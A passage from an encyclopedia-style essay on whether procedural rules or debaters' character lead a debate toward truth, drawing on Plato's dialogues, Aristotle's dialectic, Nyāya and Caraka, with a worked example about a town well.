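# Rules or character: what makes a debate seek the truth

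## What rules and character could each contribute to a debate

A debate is an exchange of reasons for and against a claim, usually between people who disagree about it. It is a form of argumentation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines as producing and exchanging reasons to support claims or to defend and challenge positions, especially where people doubt or disagree. Courts, parliaments, universities and religious schools all hold debates. People often justify debate as a way to find out what is true, because each side has a reason to look for weak points in the other's case, and a claim that survives this scrutiny deserves more trust than one nobody has challenged.

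Debates also have winners, which complicates the justification. A debater can win by finding the truth and showing it, but also by confusing the opponent, playing to the audience or changing the subject. Ancient Greek and Indian philosophers recognized this problem. Some relied on rules, with a judge to apply them and penalties for breaking them. Others thought much of the problem could be prevented by choosing debaters who would rather learn than win, ideally friends. Most theorists want some of each, but they disagree about which matters more and what one can still achieve when the other fails.

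### Debate for truth and debate for victory

The Greek terms for this difference come from Plato. Dialectic is argument by question and answer, and Plato uses the word for the form of it that aims at truth. Eristic, from *eris*, a quarrel, is argument that aims at winning, regardless of the truth. Eristic was always a pejorative term. *Dialectic And Eristic* (2014) cites the historian Theodor Gomperz's observation that people applied it only to others.

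In the *Meno*, one of the dialogues in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2* (1924), Socrates says he would tell an eristic questioner that he has given his answer and that it is the questioner's job to refute it if it is wrong. He would tell a friend the truth too, but more mildly, and would help the friend see it by building his answer from things the friend already admits to knowing.

Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy much concerned with how people know things, has three kinds of debate. In *vāda*, or discussion, two sides hold opposing claims and use sound means of knowledge to settle which is true. In *jalpa*, or disputation, both sides again hold a thesis, but they debate for victory and may use tricks. In *vitaṇḍā*, or wrangling, they also debate for victory, but one side only attacks and defends no thesis of its own. Prets (2003), in *Parley, Reason and Rejoinder*, lists the extra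 means that the *Nyāyasūtra*, the school's founding text, allows in disputation: equivocations, rejoinders, and points of defeat (*nigrahasthāna*), which are specified faults for which a judge can declare a debater the loser.

These definitions combine the aim of a debate with the moves open to the debaters, and Nyāya authors did not always emphasise the same one. Keating (2021), in *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*, quotes two accounts of discussion. The one in the *Nyāyasūtra* mentions opposing standpoints, sound means of supporting and criticising them, and the proper form of an inference, all of which an onlooker could check. Jayanta Bhaṭṭa, a ninth-century philosopher, calls discussion dispassionate discourse that results in certainty. A dispassionate (*vītarāga*) debater has no desire to win or profit, unlike the victory-seeker (*vijigīṣu*), who debates to defeat the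 other side. An onlooker cannot check whether a debater is dispassionate, at least not just by listening to the arguments.

The Mishnah, the early code of rabbinic law, distinguishes disputes by motive alone in Avot 5:17, which states that a dispute for the sake of Heaven will endure and any other will not. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Pirkei Avot.5.17* attributes the lasting kind to a desire for truth and the other to a desire for victory or gain.

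### What counts as a rule and what counts as character

A procedural rule is a norm about moves, turns, burdens or penalties that someone can apply without knowing what a debater wants. Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in the Netherlands in the twentieth century, has ten rules for a "critical discussion", the ideal exchange for resolving a disagreement on its merits. Keating lists all ten. For example, debaters may not stop each other from advancing or questioning a standpoint. Whoever advances a standpoint must defend it on request. Nobody may attack a standpoint that the other side has not put forward, or keep doubting one that the other side has conclusively defended. A chair can apply most of these rules without knowing the debaters' motives.

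The rule on language is awkward to enforce because part of it forbids debaters to misinterpret each other deliberately, which leaves a chair guessing at motives. Nyāya philosophers call the same fault *chala* and count it as a fault whether the debater meant it or not. Keating thinks their version is stronger, because a misreading obstructs the resolution of a dispute whatever its source. A stranger could also enforce their version, since it doesn't require judging motives.

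A rule isn't necessarily good just because a chair can apply it without considering the debaters' motives. Prets compares two early Indian manuals that describe much the same exchange. A debater offers a proof, the opponent raises an objection, and the debater, having no proper answer, falls back on a general counter-accusation. Vātsyāyana, the early commentator on the *Nyāyasūtra*, concludes that neither side has established anything. In the Buddhist *Upāyahṛdaya* the opponent wins, because that manual counts objections of this kind as valid refutations. The verdicts differ even though the moves are nearly the same, and neither verdict depends on anyone's motives. Anyone who trusts rules to lead a debate to the truth therefore needs an argument that the particular rules in use do so.

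Character is a debater's lasting motives and dispositions, including goodwill toward the partner. An early Sanskrit compendium of medicine, named after the physician Caraka, describes it in detail because Caraka wanted physicians to learn from discussing cases with each other. (Confusingly, he uses *vāda* for hostile debate.) In the Shree Gulabkunverba Ayurvedic Society's *Charaka Samhita (English translation)* (1949), the right partner for a friendly discussion knows the subject, keeps his temper, does not carp, and is both good at persuading others and easy to persuade. Caraka advises physicians to question and answer such a partner confidently, without fear of losing, and not to rejoice at having beaten him. A chair can stop a debater from boasting about a win but not from rejoicing in it. Caraka's list also includes learning and skill, which are not motives, and a partner could have all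 the kindly qualities and still not know enough medicine.

### What a safeguard can do

A safeguard can work on who gets into a debate, on what they do there, or on what they gain by it.

When everyone in a debate wants the truth, nobody needs to police them closely. Plato's tests for a philosophical nature and the Nyāya limits on who may be a partner in discussion both select participants for this reason. But this approach requires someone who can tell the suitable from the unsuitable, and it excludes an unpleasant person who happens to be right.

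A judge can instead forbid bad moves and punish the people who make them, which is how the points of defeat work. The judge doesn't need to know anyone's motives, but must be able to recognise a forbidden move. Someone must also have thought of the move beforehand and listed it.

Rules can also make honesty the best strategy without changing the debaters' motives. Such rules reward the result rather than penalizing particular moves, so a debater who cares only about winning argues honestly because that is the most likely way to win. The designers of debates between AI systems hope for rules with this effect. It depends on the judge, because if a clever speaker can fool the judge, the rules reward doing so.

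### One dispute in four versions

Suppose that twelve of a town's 120 people fall ill. Ada tells the town council that the well is to blame, since ten of the twelve drink from it. Ben, who owns both the well and the inn, says that it is not. In the whole town, 100 people drink from the well, including 90 of the 108 who stayed healthy. That is five in six, the same proportion as among the sick, so the figures give no reason to suspect the well. The actual cause was a supper at the inn the night before. The twelve were the only guests, and Ada and Ben both know who was there.

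Suppose Ada and Ben are both sincere and like each other, but nobody enforces any rules. Ada believes in her figure. Ben respects her and hates to look as though he is protecting his own financial interests, so he concedes. Neither thinks to count the healthy people or consider the supper, and the council closes a clean well on their advice. If either had noticed the gap, the other would have welcomed the correction, but no rule required them to look for it.

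Suppose the same two people now have a chair who makes Ben object to each ground Ada offers, and makes Ada answer him. Ben asks how many healthy people drink from the well. They count, and Ada's argument fails. She cares more about finding out what made people ill than about being right about the well, so she asks what else the twelve have in common. Ben mentions the supper, even though this means his own kitchen may be to blame. The rule forced the question about healthy people, but it didn't require Ada to keep looking after she had lost, or Ben to bring up his kitchen. Luck also played a part, since Ben might have thought of a weaker objection.

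In the insincere versions, Ada sells water from a cart and wants the well shut, while Ben wants to keep the income from both his businesses. Without enforced rules, Ben asks about the healthy people and Ada never answers. She could take her tactics from Caraka. In the Shree Gulabkunverba Ayurvedic Society's translation, he recommends using obscure and long-winded sentences, ridiculing the opponent, giving him no chance to speak, and then announcing that he has failed to reply. Caraka recommends this against an opponent of no reputation, before an ignorant assembly that is friendly or at least impartial. The council closes the well because Ada is better at this kind of debate than Ben.

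With the chair back, the ridicule stops, Ada has to answer, the count comes out and the well stays open. So far the rules have done better with two schemers than friendship did with two honest people, partly because Ben's greed made him look hard for the hole in Ada's case. This supports Keating's view that an adversarial debate can pursue the truth if both parties assent to rational norms. But nobody mentions the supper, because it would defeat Ada's case and ruin Ben's inn. The council is right about the well, but people go on eating at the inn. Neither Ada nor Ben has lied, dodged a question or misread the other, and none of the ten pragma-dialectical rules requires a debater to volunteer a damaging fact that nobody has asked about. *Dialectic And Eristic* makes the general point that an eristic arguer may follow rules for as long as they serve the desire to win, and can do without fallacies.

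### Where the positions part

Theorists disagree about whether anyone can know a debater's motives. *Just Asking! On “Friendly” Forms of Harassment* (Claeys, 2024) examines sealioning, the practice of wearing someone down with endless polite requests for evidence. It works because the sealioner looks just like an honest inquirer, so the target must either spend her time answering or seem to have no answer. Read literally, the pragma-dialectical rules protect the sealioner's right to question her and oblige her to defend what she said. So even someone who believes in rules may want to know the questioner's motives. Friends can presumably judge those better than a chair who met everyone that morning, which is one advantage of debating among friends.

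Claeys also gives a harder case, a 2020 Belgian television interview in which the host repeatedly asked the actress Sachli Gholamalizad whether her experiences of racism were real. Claeys thinks the host meant well and was eager to learn, but did the same sort of harm. If so, he would have passed even a perfect test of motives.

Rules may not work on people who do not share their purpose. In Plato's *Euthydemus*, two sophists, who teach argument for pay, set a rule before they question a boy named Clinias, that he only has to answer yes or no. He keeps to it and they make a fool of him, and when Socrates later tries to ask questions, they hold him to the rule too. Caraka advises the hostile debater to get the assembly to set a text that he already knows well. Keating, however, repeats the philosopher John Searle's remark that people who fight at one level have to cooperate at another to have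 the fight. Even victory-seekers need the debate to go on and the audience to accept the result. *Dialectic And Eristic* replies that eristic arguers cooperate while the common standards suit them and drop the standards when they get in the way. How much that matters probably depends on whether there is a judge who can stop them.

The remaining dispute is over whether good motives make rules unnecessary. Nyāya authors ask for dispassionate partners but still keep some of the points of defeat in discussion, so they cannot have thought good motives were entirely enough. A defender of character can answer that friends correct each other without a moderator, and that the threat of losing makes people cling to their mistakes. *Dialectic And Eristic* also discusses an essay on eristic by Schopenhauer, who doubted that there are many such friends. He thought that when two people disagree, each assumes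 the other is mistaken and keeps insisting even after he has begun to doubt his own view. Yet he saw a use for this stubbornness, because a better argument may occur to the speaker before the dispute ends. If so, Caraka's ideal partner, who is easy to persuade, might give up a true claim too early, and a rule that made him keep defending it would help everyone.

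## Plato: debate for those with a philosophical nature

Plato also thought that good partners for debate were rare. His remedy was to look for them in childhood and keep testing them until they were fifty. He presents this plan in the *Republic* through his teacher Socrates, who leads most of the dialogues and doesn't always speak for Plato. The *Republic* describes an ideal city ruled by philosophers, so the plan is meant to find rulers and only incidentally to improve debates. But dialectic is the last and highest of the rulers' studies, and Socrates would let very few people study it.

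### The philosophical nature

In book six of Plato's *Republic* (1930), in Paul Shorey's translation, Socrates describes the nature a philosopher must have from birth. A philosopher loves knowledge of what is eternal and unchanging, and wants all of it. Socrates derives most of the other qualities from this love. People who love something also cherish whatever is akin to it, and nothing is more akin to wisdom than truth, so a philosopher hates falsehood in any form. Socrates compares desire to a stream. If most of it runs into one channel, less is left for the others, so someone whose desires run toward learning will care little about money or bodily pleasure. A mind that contemplates all time and all existence won't think one human life very important, so it won't fear death. And a person who is orderly and brave, and neither greedy nor boastful, could hardly be unjust.

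A debater like this has few of the usual reasons for arguing dishonestly. Nobody can pay him to defend a claim or frighten him into dropping one. Even if a chair forbids ridicule and evasion, a debater who wants to win will look for a trick that is still allowed, but Socrates' philosopher has no reason to. He would also do things that rules seldom demand. In the dispute over the well, for example, he would have mentioned the supper at the inn before anyone asked.

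The stream image is weak psychology. Plenty of people love both learning and winning, and Socrates gives no evidence that one desire drains the other. But he does see that honesty isn't enough. In book seven, Plato has him call a soul maimed if it hates deliberate lies but cheerfully puts up with its own mistakes and isn't distressed when someone exposes its ignorance. Ada and Ben, who were sincere but never checked the figures, may have had this fault, whereas a philosopher would have been bothered by the possibility of being wrong.

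Socrates also lists the abilities to learn quickly and remember well, and a sense of proportion. He connects these with motive by arguing that nobody could properly love a task that is painful and achieves little, so a slow learner with a bad memory would end up hating philosophy and himself.

Adeimantus, Plato's brother and one of the speakers, then raises an objection. He says people with little practice at question and answer feel that each question leads them slightly astray. The small slips add up until they contradict what they first said and find themselves shut in, like weak players at draughts, though the truth hasn't changed. The questioner may have followed every rule, so the objection counts against relying on the rules of question and answer. It also counts against relying on the questioner's character, because Plato directs it at Socrates, who is supposed to love the truth.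 His good motives don't make up for the answerer's lack of skill. Socrates replies only to the rest of the complaint, that philosophers are useless to their cities. The training he goes on to describe could serve as a reply to the first part, since everyone who completed it would be skilled at question and answer.

### Why the young have to wait

The training starts with arithmetic and geometry, which children learn through play, partly because play shows what each of them is naturally good at. Two or three years of physical training follow. At twenty, the best of them go on to study how the subjects they learned separately fit together. Once these students have turned thirty, the selectors choose again from among them and use dialectic to test the ones they pick. This group then spends five years on dialectic and fifteen in military commands and other offices, where the selectors watch whether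 they stay steady under temptation. At fifty, thirty years after the first selection, those who remain come to see the good itself.

Plato gives Socrates two reasons for keeping younger people away from dialectic. The first is that they treat it as a game. Boys who have just discovered disputation copy the people who refuted them and enjoy refuting anyone nearby. The second is that after winning and losing many arguments, they distrust everything they used to believe, and other people think less of philosophy because of them. These boys have a debater's skill without the right purpose, a distinction Aristotle later used.

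Socrates also worries about what refutation does to a young man's morals. Suppose someone asks him what is honourable, he gives the answer he learned from the lawgiver, and an argument refutes it. The same happens with justice and everything else he respects, until he thinks the honourable is no more honourable than the base. He has lost his old principles and can't find the true ones, so he lives by whatever flatters his desires. Socrates compares him to an adopted son who discovers that his supposed parents are not his own, can't find his real ones, and begins listening to flatterers instead. Socrates thinks such people deserve pity.

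The harm in this story doesn't require anyone to cheat. The young man probably couldn't define the honourable, and the argument that showed this may have been sound, so a chair enforcing the rules would have had nothing to stop. If correct moves can do this much harm to the wrong person, rules about moves cannot be the whole remedy. This is probably the best argument in the *Republic* for choosing who may debate. But it depends on people being steadier at thirty, and Socrates supports that only with his opinion that an older man won't share the craze.

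Plato's other dialogues make the age limit look doubtful. *Cross-Examining Socrates* (Beversluis 2000) points out that the Socrates of the early dialogues will debate anybody, young or old, who speaks Greek and has a little intelligence. One of his partners, Charmides, is a boy. In the *Apology*, Socrates mentions without disapproval young men who examine people as he does. At the end of the *Theaetetus*, he tells the young Theaetetus that although they have failed to define knowledge, Theaetetus will be gentler company from now on because he won't think he knows what he doesn't. In a note to the *Republic*, Shorey denies that Plato changed his mind and observes that Socrates uses a simpler and more edifying style with the young. If that is the explanation, the pupil's age may matter less than whether the person questioning him wants him to learn.

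Another problem is who does the selecting. Socrates admits that a city unable to tell true philosophical natures from false ones will end up with the false ones as its friends or rulers, so it seems that philosophers must do the choosing. To get the first generation, he would send everyone over the age of ten out into the fields and bring up the children away from their parents' habits. Nobody would do that just to improve debate. Still, the long training makes motives easier to judge, because selectors who have watched how people behave for thirty years, including when they could profit from behaving badly, have far better evidence than someone who hears them argue once.

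### Knowledge, goodwill and frankness

Socrates usually has to argue with whoever is there. In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), he argues first with Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, then with Gorgias's young follower Polus, and finally with Callicles, an ambitious Athenian who is Gorgias's host.

Socrates pauses before refuting Gorgias. People who disagree, he says, often take a correction for jealousy, and some end up abusing each other until the listeners are sorry they came. He doesn't want Gorgias to take the refutation as a mere attack, so he explains what sort of person he is. He enjoys refuting someone who has said something untrue, but is just as glad to be refuted. He thinks he gains more from being refuted, because a false opinion on the subjects they are discussing is the greatest evil there is, and it is better to get rid of one's own than to cure someone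 else's. He offers to go on if Gorgias is the same sort of person, and to stop if he isn't.

This is a test of motive, but an easy one to pass. Gorgias says that he is that sort too, then suggests that the audience might like a rest. When the audience wants more, he says it would be shameful to refuse, since he had challenged everyone to ask him questions. A man who cared only about his reputation would have answered the same way.

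Socrates sets a higher standard with Callicles. Plato has him say that anyone testing whether a soul lives rightly needs knowledge, goodwill and frankness. Many people can't test Socrates because they aren't wise, and others are wise but don't care about him enough to tell him the truth. Gorgias and Polus are wise and friendly, but so bashful that they contradicted themselves in front of a large audience. Socrates says that Callicles has all three qualities, and that anything the two of them agree on must therefore be true.

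According to the argument, Callicles would agree to something false only if he knew no better, was too embarrassed to object, or wanted to deceive Socrates. But he is knowledgeable enough to know better, frank enough to object, and too good a friend to deceive Socrates.

But two wise, frank friends can make the same mistake. If "knowledge" means that Callicles already knows the answer, the argument succeeds, but then Socrates could just ask him. If it means a sound education, which is all Socrates gives evidence for, they may both be wrong. The argument still supports the more modest point that agreement can be worthless for several unrelated reasons. Friends may be ignorant despite their goodwill, or one may know better but be too polite to say so.

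Socrates' evidence of goodwill is ingenious. Callicles has advised him to spend less time on philosophy, and said that he was speaking out of goodwill. Socrates once overheard Callicles and three close friends warning each other against going too far into philosophy. Since Callicles gives him the advice he gives his dearest friends, Socrates concludes that he must really wish him well. (It is hard to tell how seriously he means this.)

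Goodwill also affects how people argue, as in the milder answers that Socrates keeps for friends in the *Meno*. The *Seventh Letter*, traditionally attributed to Plato, goes further. According to its author, understanding comes when people test names, definitions and perceptions against each other in kindly refutations, asking and answering without envy. Nyāya authors also want a partner in discussion to be free from envy. Scholars disagree about whether Plato wrote the letter, so it is weaker evidence of his views than the dialogues. The claim is plausible either way, because someone who resents being corrected will put his effort into resisting the correction, and may fail to understand a good argument that he would have accepted from a friend.

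### Short answers and no umpire

Socrates also makes procedural demands, all of which a stranger could enforce. In the *Gorgias*, Polus is asked what Gorgias's art is and praises it as the finest of all without naming it. Socrates then asks for short answers, which keep the answerer to the question and let the questioner see which steps he accepts. When Polus objects that he should be free to say as much as he likes, Socrates replies that he himself should then be free to leave. He offers to let Polus withdraw any earlier admission and asks him to take turns at questioning and answering.

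A stranger might also enforce the rule of short answers too strictly. Socrates soon makes a long speech himself, and excuses it because Polus had not understood the short version. A timekeeper would have cut off this explanation, which Polus needed. Socrates promises Polus the same allowance if he ever needs it, since he cares about the length of an answer only because it affects whether the other person can follow and respond.

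Socrates also asks people to say what they believe, which no chair can enforce, but he sometimes drops this demand. In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924), also translated by Lamb, the sophist Protagoras is ashamed to agree that a person can be temperate while acting unjustly, though many people say so. Socrates lets him answer on behalf of those people. He says he does not mind whether the answers are Protagoras's own opinion, because he mainly wants to test the argument, though doing so may also test the two of them.

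This conversation later breaks down over how long the answers should be. Protagoras gives a long answer about things that are good for some creatures and bad for others, and the company applauds. Socrates says he is forgetful and needs shorter answers. Protagoras asks which of them will decide how short, and says he would never have become famous if he had argued the way his opponents demanded. Socrates gets up to leave, and Callias, their host, catches hold of his cloak to stop him.

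The other guests try to make peace. Prodicus, a sophist known for fine distinctions between words, urges them to dispute with goodwill, as friends do, and not to wrangle like enemies. Hippias, another sophist, proposes that each give way a little and that they choose an umpire to watch the length of the speeches. Everyone likes this idea except Socrates. He argues that an umpire must be inferior to the debaters, equal to them or superior. It would be wrong for an inferior to oversee his superiors. An equal would only do what they would do anyway, so they wouldn't need one. And nobody is wiser than Protagoras, so it would insult him to pretend that an umpire was.

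Socrates suggests instead that Protagoras ask the questions first, so that Socrates can show him how to answer, and that they then change places. If Protagoras still won't answer properly, the whole company will beg him not to spoil the conversation. They need no single supervisor, because they will all supervise together. The others agree, and Protagoras very unwillingly gives in.

Socrates' argument against appointing an umpire is weak. It assumes that an umpire must be at least as wise as the debaters, but Hippias wanted someone to watch the length of speeches, which takes no wisdom about virtue. Athenian courts did this with a water clock. An umpire of equal ability could also be useful, because he would have no side to favour, while Socrates and Protagoras each want the style that suits them. The argument against a superior umpire depends on Socrates' compliment that nobody is wiser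 than Protagoras, so it would not apply to less eminent debaters.

Socrates' own plan also conflicts with his argument. If one inferior should not oversee Protagoras, it is hard to see why a roomful of them should, especially when they have just applauded the kind of answer Socrates is complaining about. They can only plead with Protagoras and embarrass him, though in the story that is enough because he cares what they think of him.

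The argument is stronger against an umpire with more to decide, such as whether an answer meets the question or which side has the better case. An umpire who understands less than the debaters can easily get this wrong. A group of listeners has some advantage here, since one may notice what another misses. Taking turns asking and answering is a good idea in any case, because a debater who will soon have to give short answers has a reason not to demand unfairly short ones. Taking turns is also a procedural rule, so Socrates' objection to an umpire is not an objection to rules in general.

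### What happens when Callicles stops meaning his answers

Callicles shows how little such rules can do about an insincere partner. After he praises a life of satisfying every desire, Socrates asks whether someone who spends his life scratching an itch is happy, and goes on to worse examples. Socrates then asks whether he still thinks pleasure and the good are the same. Callicles replies that he will say so to avoid contradicting himself. Socrates tells him that he is no longer a fit partner if he says things he doesn't believe. Callicles then assures him that he is serious.

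Socrates gets Callicles to admit that cowards feel at least as much pleasure as brave men. If pleasure were the good, cowards would be at least as good as the brave. Callicles answers that he has been joking, and that of course he thinks some pleasures are better than others. Socrates says he had not expected a friend to deceive him, and begs him, for friendship's sake, to stop giving random answers. Callicles then agrees with him to finish the argument and please Gorgias. When Socrates concludes that correction is better for the soul than doing as one likes, Callicles says he doesn't care about any of it and tells him to question someone else. Gorgias wants to hear the rest, so Socrates asks and answers his own questions, at one point telling himself "I certainly agree".

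Until he gives up, Callicles mostly follows the procedure, giving short answers when Socrates asks for them. But Socrates' argument by elimination no longer applies, because Callicles is agreeing for reasons unrelated to whether the claims are true.

The inquiry still has some value, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on Callicles' mood, and Socrates asks the whole company to stop him if he grants himself anything false. But he lacks an opponent who wants to find flaws in his argument. He argues that houses, ships and bodies are good when they are well ordered, that the same is true of souls, and that order in a soul is justice and temperance. Callicles says "Be it so", though earlier in the evening he would probably have asked why a ruthless man with great self-control doesn't have a well-ordered soul.

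Socrates had vouched for Callicles' frankness and goodwill. If he meant it, he was badly wrong, and if he was being ironic, he knew he didn't have the partner his argument needed. Either way, a speech and an overheard conversation were poor evidence of these qualities, which makes the long testing in the *Republic* easier to understand. Callicles also has an excuse, since someone who can't leave a debate may well start saying whatever will end it. Thorne (2018), in *Socratic Wisdom in the Gorgias and the Republic*, notes that Socrates had claimed the right to walk away from Polus, but that Socrates and Gorgias won't let Callicles go when he wants to.

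### Whether Socrates is a fair partner himself

All this assumes that Socrates is the lover of truth he says he is, which Beversluis doesn't believe. He accepts that people join these conversations voluntarily, but thinks that most do so blindly. Socrates lures them in, sometimes with flattery, and doesn't warn them that he means to refute them. He gets them to agree to harmless-looking statements and then uses these against them. It is also easier to pick a position apart, as the questioner does, than to build one. Beversluis concludes that although Socrates claims to be improving people's souls, he mostly aims "simply to win arguments".

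The charge fits some conversations better than others. Socrates warns Gorgias and offers to stop, and Callicles has watched him refute two people before his own turn comes. But if Beversluis is even half right, Plato's case has a serious problem, because someone who wanted to win could also say he was glad to be refuted. Readers have had the full text of these conversations for more than two thousand years and still disagree about what Socrates wanted, so anyone choosing debaters by character would need to know much more about them than how they argue.

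Renaud, in *The Twofold Requirements of Truth and Justice in the Gorgias*, gives a more favourable account. Socrates tells Polus to submit to the argument as he would to a doctor, and treats refutation as a painful cure. On this reading, Plato included the insincere answers deliberately, to show how hard it is to be frank. Frankness requires knowing what one thinks, which Polus doesn't, and wanting the truth even if it means losing the argument, which Callicles doesn't. This explains why Plato wrote the scenes as he did, but it defends Socrates' conduct less well. Patients usually agree to treatment and expect the doctor to know what he is doing, whereas Socrates says, even at the end, that he doesn't know how the matter stands.

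Levy sees Socrates' ridicule of Callicles as a means of shaming him into moral improvement. That may well be the intention, but Socrates had blamed shame for the false answers of Gorgias and Polus, so it was risky to use it on Callicles, the one partner he had praised for not being bashful.

Thorne's explanation is that Socrates mirrors whoever he is talking to. In the *Republic* he is courteous to old Cephalus, who welcomes him warmly. The sophist Thrasymachus insults Socrates and treats the argument as a contest that one side must lose. Socrates answers with sarcasm and, Thorne says, with eristic argument, going little further than he needs to silence his opponent. He later gives Glaucon and Adeimantus a much fuller account. This explanation concedes a good deal to Beversluis, since it means Socrates sometimes argues to win. It also supports Plato's view that the choice of partner matters,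 because the same man reasons better with friends than with an enemy.

A more hopeful reading of Plato is that the rules can improve people's character. Taking turns is a small exercise in justice, keeping an answer short takes moderation, and risking a wrong answer takes some courage. On this view nobody has to be good before starting, because people become better by practising. Theaetetus seems to be an example. But the boys in the *Republic* constantly refute and are refuted, and they get worse, while Callicles only gets angrier. If this is because they never took part in the right spirit, then that spirit has to come from somewhere other than the rules, at least at first.

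## Aristotle: rules anyone can follow, purposes that differ

Plato wanted only a few people to learn the skill of debate, and he wanted those same people to have the right motives. His pupil Aristotle treated the skill and the motives separately. His handbook of dialectic, the *Topics*, offers a method for arguing about any problem from premises that most people, or the wise, accept. He compares it to medicine, where a doctor who does everything that could help has mastered the art even if the patient dies. Anyone can learn the method, and Aristotle doesn't ask about learners' motives before teaching it. He thinks motives matter, but mostly for how people use the method once they've learned it.

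### Capacity and purpose

Aristotle considers rhetoric, the art of persuading an audience, the counterpart of dialectic. In the *Rhetoric*, he says that a single art covers both real and merely apparent means of persuasion, just as dialectic covers both real and apparent deductions. Someone who has learned it can therefore spot a bad argument or make one. What makes a person a sophist is "not his faculty, but his moral purpose". The faculty (*dynamis*) is a capacity that can serve good or bad ends, as knowledge of drugs would help a doctor or a poisoner. The purpose (*prohairesis*) is what the person has chosen to do with it. Aristotle adds that "rhetorician" can refer to either the skill or the purpose, whereas in dialectic "dialectician" refers to the skill and "sophist" to the purpose.

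In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle compares the philosopher with the dialectician and the sophist. All three discuss the same things and look alike from outside. The philosopher differs from the dialectician in capacity, because he claims to know things that the dialectician only tests, and from the sophist in the purpose of his life. A life's purpose is broader than what someone wants from one debate, and it is closer to what Plato's selectors spent thirty years trying to find out.

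At the beginning of *On Sophistical Refutations*, his book on fake refutations, Aristotle defines the sophist as someone who makes money from apparent but unreal wisdom. The sophist needs to seem wise more than to be wise, so he studies arguments that only look valid. Aristotle says they fool inexperienced people, who are like someone seeing tin from a distance and taking it for silver. He later distinguishes sophists from quarrelsome people, who cheat just to win. Both use the same arguments but with different motives, so nobody could tell from a record of what they said which was which.

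A listener could still tell that both were cheating. Aristotle compares them to runners who foul because they will do anything to win. In an argument, the foul is a premise that only seems generally accepted, or a conclusion that only seems to follow, and someone with training can find it without asking about the speaker's motive. The argument is bad even if its conclusion is true, because it misleads people about why the conclusion is true. But the quality of an argument doesn't always reveal the speaker's purpose, since an honest person can commit a fallacy by mistake and a sophist may use a sound argument when it suits him.

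### Why a neutral skill might favour the truth

Aristotle thinks skill in persuasion helps people find the truth, even though it helps both sides equally. What is true and just, he says, is nearly always easier to prove and to believe, so it naturally tends to prevail. If judges decide wrongly, he blames the speakers who should have persuaded them. He wants people to learn to argue both sides of a question so that they can see the facts clearly and answer an unfair opponent, but not so that they can persuade anyone of what is wrong. He admits that the skill can do great harm when misused, but says the same of strength, health, wealth and every other good thing except virtue.

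This also suggests an answer to Adeimantus, who compared people with little practice at answering questions to weak draughts players. Aristotle makes a similar comparison, with people who are clumsy at reckoning with counters and lose out to experts. He says that experts in a subject often lose arguments to people who know nothing about it, because the experts fail to draw the necessary distinctions. He thinks practice is an effective remedy. One old trick, asking loosely connected questions until the answerer said something absurd, had become less effective by his time because people had learned to ask what the questions had to do with the subject.

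Amateurs can also test people who claim to be experts, because some of what an expert must know is common knowledge. Someone who has never sailed, for example, can expose a supposed navigator who doesn't know where the sun rises.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that truth has an advantage. Aristotle offers no evidence for it in the *Rhetoric*, and he concedes in the *Topics* that a person may believe something false more firmly than the truth. He doesn't rely on that advantage in court. Jurors decide other people's affairs, so they tend to favour whoever pleases them, and Aristotle approves of how the Areopagus, an Athenian court, made speakers keep to the point. He thinks the political assembly needs such a rule less, because its citizens are deciding about their own interests and will watch for irrelevance themselves. If he is right, how much a debate needs rules depends on what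 the listeners want as well as on what the debaters want.

Even an honest inquirer needs more than skill. Aristotle says that seeing what follows from each of two hypotheses helps, but the inquirer must still choose the right one, which takes a natural ability to like what is true and dislike what is false. This ability is similar to Plato's philosophical nature, but Aristotle requires it only for the final choice, whereas Plato required it before anyone could start.

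### Playing one's part

The *Topics* is about a kind of debate that Erik Krabbe describes in a chapter of Ribeiro's *Rhetoric and Argumentation in the Beginning of the XXIst Century* (2009). A questioner proposes a problem, such as whether virtue is teachable, and an answerer takes one side. The questioner then tries to deduce the opposite from premises the answerer grants. The answerer mostly says yes or no and doesn't have to argue for his own side.

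Aristotle says that nobody before him had worked out what the answerer should do when he and the questioner are inquiring together. A learner should always say what he thinks, and a competitor should try to look unaffected by the questions, but neither rule suits an inquiry. Aristotle starts from the principle that a good argument has premises that are more acceptable than its conclusion. If the answerer defends a view that most people reject, the questioner is trying to prove something popular, so the answerer should grant only premises that are more popular still. If he defends a popular view, the questioner has to prove something unpopular, so the answerer should grant whatever is generally accepted, and even unpopular premises if they are less unpopular than the conclusion. If people have no settled opinion of his view, he should grant what seems true and anything else more acceptable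 than the conclusion. Krabbe points out that an answerer who follows these rules helps to build a refutation of his own thesis whenever a good one is possible.

The answerer doesn't have to believe the thesis. He can defend Heraclitus's claim that good and evil are the same thing, as long as he answers as Heraclitus would. By this standard, Callicles could have gone on defending a view he no longer held, and his mistake was to stop checking what he granted.

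Playing the part well helps people find the truth because it shows where a failure comes from. Aristotle distinguishes taking up a wrong position from defending a position badly. If the answerer has defended his thesis as well as anyone could and still ends in absurdity, the fault probably lies in the thesis. But the absurdity shows only that the thesis conflicts with opinions people find more acceptable, and those opinions may be false. Dow argues in *Dialectic, Persuasion and Science in Aristotle* that all the uses of dialectic involve reasoning that improves someone's epistemic position, which roughly means that it leaves them better placed to know the truth. That seems about right, since someone can be better placed to know the truth without having reached it.

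All this takes two people, so Aristotle calls it a common task that neither side can do properly alone. Anyone who obstructs it is a bad partner. A questioner obstructs it by asking contentious questions, and an answerer by refusing to grant what is obvious. People who are merely competing have no common goal, because only one of them can win.

It is less clear whether partners in a common task may also try to beat each other. Aristotle advises questioners to hide where their argument is going, for example by asking for premises out of order or by sometimes objecting to their own case. Jacques Brunschwig argued in 1986 that dialectic has no winners or losers, and treated this advice as a lapse. Mendonça (2024) replies in *Vencedores e derrotados no debate dialético de acordo com Aristóteles* that an honest debate can have both. He imagines an answerer who says it is right to eat animals.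 If the questioner first asks him to grant that eating animals makes them suffer and that causing suffering is wrong, the answerer will see the refutation coming and refuse. The questioner does better to start further back, by asking whether animals have sensation. Mendonça's view is more convincing, because someone who can't see where a premise leads is more likely to judge it on its merits. Another tactic on Krabbe's list, adding irrelevant points to hide flaws in the argument, is harder to excuse.

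### An answerer who spoils the argument

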